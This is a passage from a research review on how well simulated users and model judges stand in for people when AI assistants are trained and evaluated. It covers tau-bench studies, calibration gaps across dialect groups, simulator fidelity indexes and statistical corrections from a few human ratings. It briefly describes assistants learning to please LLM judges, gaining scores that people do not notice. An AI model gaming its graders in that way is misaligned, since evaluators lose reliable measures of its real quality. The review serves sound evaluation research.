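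When the fine-tuned user was the tester, the assistant trained with it had a larger advantage over the one trained with real openings in longer conversations. Both assistants scored lower as conversations got longer, but the one trained with real openings declined faster. When the tester was the role-playing user with real openings, the gap stayed about the same. Part of the growth in the first test could come from selection, because the fine-tuned user determines when a conversation ends, and the longer conversations may be the difficult ones.

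In the study with people, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also tended to win more often in later turns. But after each choice, both assistants continued from the preferred reply, so a rejected reply did not affect later turns. The study may therefore understate how much the gap between the assistants would grow if each person used only one.

### Does the cross-test predict what people prefer?

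Suh and colleagues propose cross-simulator testing as a practical substitute for testing with people. It would save money, since they paid their participants $10 each, about $2,800 in total, to compare only three assistants.

The cross-test picked the assistant that people preferred, but it overstated the value of training with plain role-play. With the fine-tuned user as tester, that training raised the score by 12.0 points, more than half of the 21.6 points gained by training with the fine-tuned user itself. People noticed no improvement from it. Points and win rates are different scales, so they need not be proportional, but a developer who saw a 12-point gain confirmed in tests with two unfamiliar simulated users would expect people to notice some improvement.

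The judges are a likely reason. The cross-test replaced the simulated user but kept the two language models whose scores the assistants had learned to raise. An assistant that had learned to write what those judges score highly, such as thorough, neatly structured answers, would do well with any simulated user. On WildBench, which used three different judges, the assistant trained with plain role-play had a win rate of 55.4% against the untrained one, much closer to the 50.6% it had with people. The tasks differed too, so the judges may not account for the whole difference. A developer who runs a cross-test should still change the source of the scores as well as the simulated user.

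Three assistants are also very few for testing a prediction. People did not distinguish between the bottom two, and agreement on the winner would happen by chance one time in three. In a stricter test, people would compare the assistants trained with real openings, personas and the larger simulators, where the predicted differences are smaller.

Testing on writing tasks made a clear result more likely. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user met more of the requirements than the one trained with plain role-play, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or programming. Suh and colleagues reasonably chose writing because anyone can do it without revealing private information, but the 57.3% win rate probably does not carry over to people who want help with code.

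The benefit may also come more from the real conversations than from the simulation. The researchers trained another assistant without a simulated user, by having it write the next reply in recorded WildChat conversations. On WildBench, it beat all the assistants trained with role-play and was about even with the one trained with the fine-tuned user, winning 49.3% of comparisons against it. WildBench suits this method because it also asks for a single reply to a fixed conversation. In the cross-simulator test, which uses whole conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user was 0.9 to 2.2 points ahead. People did not compare the two assistants, so it is unknown whether they would notice this advantage.

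### Simulators that also give the ratings

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) combines the simulated user with the judge. Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden note with the user's thoughts about the last reply, whether the reply followed the instructions, and a rating from 1 to 5. The user may think "this misses half of what I asked" but only rephrase the request. An assistant trained with this simulator can learn from the hidden rating.

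WildChat users left no such notes, so a large language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote 238,636 of them by guessing what each user had thought. The simulator therefore learned one model's view of people's reactions. The researchers compared its ratings with those people had given to 909 conversations after getting help with mathematics or a document. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.38 for the smallest simulator, with 4 billion parameters, and 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. For the largest, with 27 billion, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.34, and the difference was not significant.

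The researchers then trained a small assistant in five ways and measured the share of WildBench requirements it met:

| Simulated user | Source of the score | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | none | 28.8% |
| Prompted | separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | its own rating | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned on messages | separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned with hidden notes | separate judge | 41.1% |
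| Fine-tuned with hidden notes | its own rating | 41.4% |

Training with any of the simulated users raised the result by at least 11 points, and the choice among them made a difference of less than 2. Repeated samples from the same trained assistant varied by up to 1 point, not counting random variation in training. The evidence better supports using the hidden ratings to save computing, since they cut the computation for a training run by more than half without lowering the result.

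Naous and colleagues did not test these assistants with people or with other simulated users. They used human ratings only to check the simulator, and those ratings were of other assistants' conversations. If the simulator overrates some kind of answer, an assistant trained on its ratings will learn to give that kind of answer. Gemini both wrote the notes and judged WildBench, so the benchmark will reveal this problem only if Gemini does not overrate the same answers.

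Naous and colleagues call their results consistent with those of Suh and colleagues, but the gains differ in size. Both teams trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and used WildBench. Replacing a prompted simulated user that had a real opening with a fine-tuned one raised the share of requirements met by 5.1 points in the earlier study and 0.8 in the later one. Conversations in the later study had at most three turns instead of five, which would leave less room for an advantage that grows with length. The later study also used smaller simulators and different judges, so length is only one possible explanation.

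### Nine test users, two trained agents

In a broader test, also from October 2026, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026, *MIMESIS*) trained one agent with GPT-5.5 playing the user and another with a purpose-built simulator of 9 billion parameters. They tested both agents with nine other simulated users in eight environments. The agent trained with the purpose-built simulator scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 against the other agent's 26.1.

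All nine simulated users gave the same result, so it is unlikely to depend on the quirks of one. This is weaker evidence about the value of the simulator, because all nine tests compare the same two agents. If one training run happened to go well, its agent would probably win with every user.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, measured how large such luck can be. They weakened a simulated user by giving each sentence of its replies up to a 40% chance of being replaced by a note that it was inaudible. They trained agents with clear or weakened users and tested them with both. On a set of retail tasks, the agent trained with the clear user succeeded 53.9% of the time with clear users and 41.2% with the weakest. Training with the weakest users gave 47.1% and 39.2%, so it did not help even when the agent was tested with the weakest users.

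On booking tasks, some agents trained with weakened users did about 3 points better with such users than the agent trained with clear users. These few gains could be luck, because three training runs with identical settings differed by as much as 6.1 points. The results with a standard learning method therefore did not support Lemon and Liu's advice to train for harder conditions.

The length of training also mattered. In an exploratory test, Bao and colleagues trained one agent with a 20-billion-parameter simulated user and another with a 120-billion-parameter one. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better than the other with the simulator it had trained with, but after eight passes each did worse.

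The 6.1-point spread applies to one set of booking tasks, so it can't serve as a margin of error for other studies. Suh and colleagues also trained only one assistant of each size per simulator, but the simulators ranked the same on WildBench for assistants of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so luck is a less likely explanation for the ranking. A training run of the wallpaper program needs only 80 ratings from a proxy, so the developer can avoid relying on single runs by training several copies with each proxy before comparing the proxies.

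## User studies: agent test scores with simulated and real users

A developer can also test the same unchanged system first with a simulated user and then with people. Apart from chance, any difference between the two scores comes from the user. Several recent studies did this with agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, such as a shop's order system. These agents do not learn during the test, so the studies measure how well scores from simulated users match scores from people, but not how a learning system would develop on their ratings.

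### How τ-bench works

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), from 2024, is a customer-service test with 115 tasks from an online shop and 50 from an airline. One language model plays the customer and another is the agent under test. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, give the example of a customer who regrets ordering a 500 ml water bottle and wants a 1,000 ml one instead, in another material if necessary. Only the customer gets these instructions. The agent has the company's rules and tools for reading and changing orders, and must find out the rest by asking.

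After the conversation, software checks whether the database matches the single correct result and whether the agent's messages contain all the required facts. The agent succeeds only if both checks pass. The simulated customer doesn't rate the agent, but its messages affect the score because the agent can't make the right change if those messages omit the request.

### People in the customer's place

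Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated customers, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching 77.8% with those that produced the highest scores. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences, added unprompted that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

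Across the sample, GPT-4o as a simulated user was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29% for people, and it changed its request or approach in 19% of turns, compared with 8% for people. When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, one person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologized and suggested something else to do first.

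Four of the simulators were models that developers had fine-tuned to behave like users or to sound human. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, but a lower success rate does not prove that a simulator is realistic. Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

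The human baseline may be too cooperative. The researchers used GPT-5 to screen the conversations for whether the person had played the role properly and answered the survey carefully, and kept only those that passed. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If the screening removed careless or stubborn participants, the real gap is larger than the reported one.

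### The six parts of the User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine six comparisons with people into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four of them concern conduct:

- **Style:** for example, the length and politeness of messages.
- **Information:** how many details the customer gives, and how early.
- **Clarification:** questions and expressions of doubt or certainty.
- **Reaction to errors:** emotion, accusations and changes of approach.

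Each of these parts averages several measures. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

For GPT-4o's politeness, this is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6.

The fifth part concerns outcomes. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, according to the agent's average success with all the simulators, and calculate the expected calibration error:

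ECE = the sum over bands of (share of tasks in the band) × |success with the simulator − success with people|.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 40% of equally many hard ones with simulated users, but on 60% of each with real users. The average success rates match, but the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2, so the outcome score, 100 × (1 − ECE), is 80.

For the sixth part, people and language models rate the same conversations. The researchers convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and the score is 100 × (1 − the average absolute difference). The index is the unweighted average of all six parts. The table's column for people compares the three human groups with one another.

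| Part | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, at 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people. The human score for ratings looks too high to come from individual survey answers, because that would mean two strangers seldom differed by even one step on a five-point scale. It may compare group averages instead. Even with a rating score of 75, people's index would be 89.

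The index is not very useful to a developer who only needs realistic success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced those rates as well as a second group of people did, yet it had the fourth-lowest index. The reaction score should also be interpreted cautiously, because the software counts certain words in every turn, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

A model's general ability was a weak predictor of its fidelity. Zhou and colleagues compared the index with each model's standing on Chatbot Arena and found a reliable link only within the GPT series. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored slightly lower than the small Claude 3 Haiku. Developers therefore can't assume that a stronger model will make a simulator more realistic.

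Telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration did not solve the problem either. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as the researchers intended, but its rate of expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13% of turns, further from the human rate of 6%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

### How far the score depends on the simulating model

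The same agent can get different scores with different simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 shop tasks and changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure averages only three runs, but the 9-point gap between the two Claude models is about three times its standard error.

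The spread was wider in a visual test from November 2026. In Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Visual Gym*, an assistant watches a simulated kitchen and advises a simulated cook, who does the work and makes mistakes at set points. The researchers kept Gemini 3.7 Flash as the assistant and had four models play the cook in the same 90 episodes:

| Model playing the cook | Finished in time | Finished at all | Words from the cook per episode |
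|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.9% | 56.7% | 229 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.3% | 48.9% | 215 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.1% | 52.2% | 147 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.2% | 27.8% | 424 |

The first three success rates lie within 8 points of one another, a spread that chance could explain with 90 episodes. The range from 2.2% to 28.9% therefore depends on one model, Qwen3.8-27B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it may have struggled with the complicated instructions for playing a user. A weak simulated user lowers success rates more here than in τ-bench because the cook carries out the task, and a cook who cannot follow a recipe will fail however good the advice is.

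### Errors in opposite directions

Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for each group they compared. Each person completed four of 18 shop tasks. The researchers chose the tasks by running GPT-4o as both agent and customer five times on each candidate task, then picking three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from zero successes to five.

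With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 50% in the simulation. The averages are close because the simulation's errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had always failed in the simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. The calibration error was 15.1 points.

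Some of the error on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. A simulated score of 0% can be too low but not too high, and a task that succeeds 30.8% of the time with any customer will still fail five times in a row by chance in 16% of cases. New simulated runs on the chosen tasks would have removed this effect. The overestimate at the 60% level is stronger evidence because an error there could have gone either way, but it comes from only three tasks.

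The match was worse for some groups. Within the United States, Seshadri and colleagues compared White participants who said they mostly spoke Standard American English with Black participants who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The table shows the results for people aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries:

| Group | Calibration error | Success with people |
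|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Across all ages, the success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The difference in success rates remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English.

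The study compares every group with the same simulated scores, so calibration error will tend to be larger for groups with which the agent often fails. The design also can't separate dialect from other differences between the two American groups. The smaller groups in the table have only about 27 conversations at each difficulty level, so chance alone could produce a calibration error of around 7 points. The evidence for a difference between the American dialect groups as a whole is therefore much stronger than the evidence for one between, say, India and Kenya.

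Changing the prompt made the simulated customer match some groups better and others worse. Telling it to be less polite improved the match by 6.2 points for Indian participants but worsened it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it a typical name and a home city improved the match by 7.9 points for India but worsened it by 8.6 for Kenya.

### Where the two studies agree and differ

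Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite and usually make the agent look more successful than it is with people. Neither found a prompt that reliably fixes this.

The studies disagree about hard tasks. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks, which suggests that simulated customers don't always make the agent's work easier. The studies also differ on how well GPT-4o simulates customers. Its calibration error was 9.6 points in Zhou and colleagues' test, barely above the 8.1 points between groups of people, but 15.1 points with Seshadri and colleagues' American participants.

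Differences in method could explain much of this. Zhou and colleagues sorted 165 tasks by the average result across all the simulators, so a chance low score with one simulator hardly affected the sorting, while Seshadri and colleagues sorted 18 tasks by the results of the simulated customer they were checking. The agents also differed, and a customer who leaves out details may be harder for GPT-4o to handle than for the newer GPT-5.2.

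In both studies, the participants played customers with assigned goals. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users, and found the user alone at fault in 62% of the human conversations and 40% of the simulated ones. Some participants probably overlooked part of their instructions, which real customers are less likely to do with their own goals. The agent's scores with human participants may therefore underestimate how well it would do with real customers.

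### The range of users a simulator covers

A simulator can match people's average behavior and still leave out many kinds of people, just as a network trained on everyone's ratings loses the differences between raters. Mehri, Laban and colleagues measured this for 24 simulators in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (May 2026).

They took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had each simulator pursue the same goals with an assistant. A language model described how each user made requests, responded, gave background and expressed themselves. Software then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If P and Q are the shares of real and simulated conversations in each cluster, and M is the average of P and Q, the gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

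JS = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M),

where KL is the divergence used earlier to measure how far a system has moved. The result is zero if real and simulated users fall into every cluster equally often.

On coding, the gap between two sets of real users was 0.028, while the gap between real users and the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.246. Gemini rarely produced the terse, businesslike users in the real data and produced too many who greeted the assistant and thanked it warmly. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation narrowed the gap only to 0.226. The simulators' gaps were larger on writing, where the closest was UserLM-8b, the fine-tuned user from *Flipping the Dialogue*, at 0.411, compared with 0.020 between real users. UserLM-8b had also learned from WildChat, which probably helped.

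Fidelity on one kind of task did not carry over to another. The small fine-tuned model humanlm-opinion came within 0.001 of Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, but its User-Sim Index of 46.9 was the lowest of all 31 simulators in τ-bench. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions exactly, while a simulated WildChat user needs only a general goal. The two studies also measure different things, since Mehri and colleagues looked only at conduct, not at ratings or the assistant's success.

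### Writing like a user and judging like one

Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AutoSim*, tested a simulated search user that judges results and writes messages. It judged results well but wrote messages badly.

As a judge, the simulator rated the passages found by 12 search systems. The researchers compared the resulting ranking of systems with one from expert relevance judgements by the US standards institute NIST. They used Kendall's correlation, the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The correlation was 0.66 on the 2023 test collection and 0.91 on those from 2024 and 2025. A value of 0.91 means that about 63 of the 66 pairs were in the same order. The agreement did not depend on giving the simulator a persona. It was less reliable for similar systems, with the correlation falling to 0.33 for the six closest ones in 2023, which could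 be due to chance.

The simulator's messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for messages written by people. The human messages came from the organizers of the test collections, not from people searching for their own purposes. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran the same search method on both kinds of message and scored the results with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing relevant passages near the top. On the 2024 collection, the method scored 0.016 with the human messages and 0.152 with the simulated ones. A developer who tested only with simulated messages and required a score of at least 0.05 would have approved a method that rarely placed relevant passages near the top for the human messages.

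Shorter messages helped only partly. When instructed to be brief, the simulator wrote about nine words per message but still overestimated the score by 0.087. After it was fine-tuned on the human messages, the error was 0.014, too small to distinguish from zero. On 41 easier turns from 2023, none of the simulators had a detectable bias, so the problem may be limited to searches that people do badly on.

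### What carries over to a proxy that only rates

The wallpaper proxy only presses "like" or "dislike", so it has no way to be too wordy or to reveal an order number too early. Most of the findings about conduct therefore don't apply to it. To judge whether such a proxy is accurate, a developer needs the results on ratings.

Model ratings show a mixed bias. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1 as a typical case, comparing its ratings with people's ratings of the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher for human-likeness on a three-point scale and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again on a five-point scale, but slightly lower for task completion. An upward bias of the same size for every agent would cancel in a comparison, as the constant c did in the earlier analysis. Zhou and colleagues could not check whether the bias was the same across agents because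 they had people rate only one.

Replacing the ratings with τ-bench's automatic check would not avoid the problem. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures. Some of these people may have been wrong, because they could not see the database. But the check can also be too strict, since it accepts only one final result even if another would satisfy the customer.

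Simulated users can give lower ratings than real users. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus and created a simulated twin of each person from a detailed survey. Most ratings did not differ significantly, but the twins rated their satisfaction with the products they chose at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the humans. However, each twin rated its own shopping trip and chose the same product as its human only 1.3% of the time, so the lower ratings could come from worse choices rather than stricter rating.

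A study can measure ranking agreement only if it includes several systems. AutoSim measures this for relevance judgements. In the kitchen test, 45 people each tried three assistants and ranked them. Scores from two language-model judges agreed with 78.5% of these people's pairwise preferences. The judges saw the true state of the kitchen, an advantage that a proxy rating wallpaper or music would not have.

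### The case for keeping simulated users

None of these researchers recommends giving up simulated users. Zhou and colleagues value them for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons. Running their 31 simulators once on each of 165 tasks produces 5,115 conversations, more than ten times the number they collected from people. A developer can also test a new version of an agent with the same fixed simulator, whereas a new group of people would differ from the last. Sun and colleagues add that companies may change an assistant every week, while a conventional user study takes weeks to plan, recruit for and analyse.

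Zhou and colleagues propose comparing many agents in simulation first, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. They argue that agreement among several simulators makes a result more credible but can't replace this human check. If the simulators all volunteer too much information, for example, they would hide the advantage of an agent that asks good questions.

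## How to check a proxy and spend a small human budget

People can repeat only a few of the comparisons a developer runs on a proxy. The number depends on how much the developer can trust the proxy, and the common ways of checking a proxy can give conflicting results.

### Three yardsticks

The agreement rate measures how often a proxy matches human judgements on single items, while ranking agreement measures whether it puts whole settings or systems in the same order as humans do. A third measure is how closely a proxy behaves like a human, for example in how often a rater presses "like" or how long a simulated user's messages are. This kind of comparison makes up most of the User-Sim Index.

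A proxy can behave like a person without reflecting that person's taste. For example, if the developer shuffles Ines's 80 ratings among the 80 patterns, the number of "likes" stays the same, but the ratings no longer show which patterns she likes.

A high agreement rate can also mislead. Suppose people judge 100 patterns from each of two settings, A and B, and like 54 of A's and 50 of B's. One proxy overrates stripes, so it rejects ten flower patterns that people liked in A and accepts ten striped patterns that they disliked in B. Another proxy gets 30 patterns wrong in each setting, rejecting 15 that people liked and accepting 15 that they disliked.

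| Setting | "Likes" from people | "Likes" from the stripe-loving proxy | "Likes" from the careless proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 44 | 54 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Agreement with people | – | 90% | 70% |

The proxy with 90% agreement puts the worse setting 16 points ahead, while the one with 70% agreement gets both scores right.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate the worst case for this problem. If a judge agrees with the true ratings at rate r for every system, its ranking of two systems is guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 90% agreement, the difference must exceed 20 points. To guarantee the order of two systems 4 points apart, agreement must exceed 98%. Errors that are equal for every system still cancel.

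In the worst case, which can realistically occur, a proxy ranks classifiers in exactly the reverse of their true order. Dorner and colleagues prove that this happens when several yes-or-no classifiers are graded against the answers of a weaker one, and each is right whenever the weaker one is right. The better classifiers differ from the weaker one only where they correct its mistakes, and the grading counts every correction as an error.

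### Does a more accurate reward model train a better system?

Developers still usually choose a reward model by its agreement rate, so it matters how well that rate predicts results. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which made 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how accurately the substitute predicted the gold model's preferences. They then optimized a language model against the substitute and calculated how much this achieved of the gain from optimizing directly against the gold model.

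The rank correlation between accuracy and this gain was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO reinforcement learning. The most accurate proxy often did not produce the best system. The mean reciprocal rank of its system (the average of 1/rank) was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.5 for a system that always came second.

The choice of test items also mattered. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics questions correlated at 0.61 with results in mathematics, whereas accuracy on ordinary chat correlated at only 0.29. With PPO, the most informative test pairs contained one highly ranked answer and one middling one, probably because PPO moves the language model towards highly ranked answers. A wallpaper developer should therefore check the proxy on patterns from a well-tuned program as well as on early, clumsy ones.

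The ten models started from the same network and differed mainly in the amount of random label error. Candidate proxies in practice also differ in their systematic preferences, so accuracy is probably a poorer guide than these correlations suggest. The story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues also suggests this. Both studies used a gold model in place of people. A low agreement rate is a good reason to discard a proxy, but a lead of a few points is a weak reason to prefer one.

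### Ten deliberate faults

Another way to find out what a yardstick measures is to damage a simulated user on purpose and see whether its score falls. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, from November 2026, reports such a test. It starts from real sessions in which people worked with an agent on web apps, games and other products. GPT-5.6 Terra replays each session as the user, once normally and once with one of ten faults:

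- Two faults distort comparisons between agents. The user favours one agent, or stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does.
- Three change typical behaviour. The user approves broken work, stops too early, or states every requirement at the start.
- Five misrepresent the individual. The user pursues another goal, forgets firm requirements, changes writing style, changes language, or starts debugging for the agent.

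A set of measures counts as catching a fault if at least one measure in the set fell reliably. By this generous standard, the measures from two earlier projects, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, caught six faults each, and those from a third, VISTA, caught five. None of the three sets caught favouritism, the fault most likely to make a developer choose the wrong agent.

The combined scores were worse. When the researchers told simulated users to accept broken work, the normal user should have scored higher in nearly every pair, but it did so in only 34% of pairs under SimulatorArena's combined score, 37% under VISTA's and 29% under SWE-Together's. SimulatorArena's score includes a rating of the interaction, and SWE-Together's counts corrections and signs of frustration. These measures all look better when the user complains less, which helps to explain the results.

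Two faults can also cancel each other out. Normal simulated users kept going longer than real people, so cutting their sessions short made their mix of actions more lifelike and raised the score for that mix by 18 points out of 100.

The researchers' set of measures caught all ten faults, but the researchers had also chosen those faults. The set's measures of group behaviour could not detect a population in which half the users approved broken work. Reading the conversations is not an easy alternative either. Two human raters who saw normal and faulty replays side by side identified the faulty one 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right, when guessing would give 50%.

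The researchers then scored six intact simulators on 351 real sessions. The ranking column shows how well each simulator ordered nine agents. The next two columns show how closely it resembled users as a group and how faithfully it matched the individual user. The overall score is the geometric mean of all three.

| Simulator | Ranking | Group | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
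| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator leads in all three columns. The one with the best overall score ordered about 26 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly, while SimulatorArena's ordered about 30. With only nine agents, this difference could be luck. The reference order also came from real users' reactions as labelled by the same language model that labelled the simulated ones. MIMESIS-9B ranked agents worst, but the agent that Phan and colleagues trained with it had beaten its rival with all nine test users. A simulator that ranks agents poorly may therefore still be useful for training them.

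The wallpaper developer can use the method with little effort by altering a copy of the proxy to rate striped designs higher and running the same check on it. If the copy also passes, the check cannot rule out that the original has such a bias.

### Correcting many proxy ratings with a few human ones

Human ratings can also correct the proxy's score directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small set of n items that both people and the model have rated, and a much larger set of N items that only the model has rated. The estimate of the average human rating is

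(proxy average on the N items) − (average of proxy rating minus human rating on the n items).

The second term estimates the proxy's bias, so the corrected figure is right on average however bad the proxy is. Its 95% confidence interval is

± 1.96 × √(variance of (proxy − human) / n + variance of proxy / N).

Suppose people rate 200 patterns from one setting and like 80 of them. The proxy marks 120 of the same 200 as liked, including 76 of the 80 that people liked. It also marks 62% of another 10,000 patterns as liked. Its bias on the shared patterns is 60% − 40% = 20 points, and subtracting that from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 42%, give or take 6.3 points. The 200 human ratings alone give 40%, give or take 6.8 points, so the 10,000 extra proxy ratings reduce the margin of error by only half a point.

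A weight λ improves on this. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, use

human average + λ × (proxy average on the N items − proxy average on the n items),

where the best λ is the covariance of the human and proxy ratings divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the proxy's. A useless proxy gets a weight near 0. Here λ is 0.57, the estimate becomes 41%, and the margin shrinks to 5.5 points, which is what 300 human ratings would give without a proxy.

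The number of human ratings a proxy can save depends on the correlation ρ between human and proxy ratings. With unlimited proxy ratings, n human ratings give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) human ratings would alone, so a correlation of 0.71 halves the number needed. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate at a task than the system it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number by more than half. Their theorem concerns tasks with right and wrong answers, so it does not set a limit for matters of taste such as wallpaper, but it is a reason to be cautious about expecting 50 human ratings to replace 1,000.

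*PPI++* guarantees results no worse than those from human ratings alone, but only for large samples. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyzed small samples, where chance affects the choice of λ. For normally distributed ratings, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 human ratings and 0.07 for 200. Using the same ratings to choose λ and to calculate the margin also tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the ratings in half and using each half to choose λ for the other avoids this, but raises the threshold for 20 ratings to 0.35.

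The correction assumes that people rate a random sample of the same patterns that the proxy rates, that their ratings are independent, and that the developer did not train the proxy on that sample. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a version for developers who have to train the proxy on the same few human ratings. A correction from one setting does not apply to another, because the proxy's bias can differ between them.

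If an interactive program learned from the proxy, the correction estimates how much people would like the patterns it then produced, but cannot show what it would have produced had it learned from people. The method therefore fits best at the end of a human trial, when a program that people have trained generates thousands of patterns and they can rate only some.

### The alternative annotator test

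A different question is whether a model may take one person's place on a panel of raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, answer it with at least three people and about 50 to 100 randomly chosen items:

1. Leave out one person, say Ana. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who agree with the model, and the share who agree with Ana.
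2. Let ρ_model be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as Ana, and ρ_Ana the share on which she does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether ρ_model > ρ_Ana − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the model. The researchers use 0.1 when the people are crowdworkers and 0.2 when they are experts.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for making several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

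For step 3, let d be 1 on items where Ana does better, −1 where the model does better, and 0 for ties. The statistic is t = (average of d − ε) / (s/√n), where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of items. Suppose the model is better on 26 of 100 items, Ana is better on 18, and they tie on 56. The average of d is −0.08 and s is 0.66, so with ε = 0.1, t is −2.7 and the model wins (p ≈ 0.004). With ε = 0, t would be −1.2 and the model would not win, so anyone reporting a pass should also report ε.

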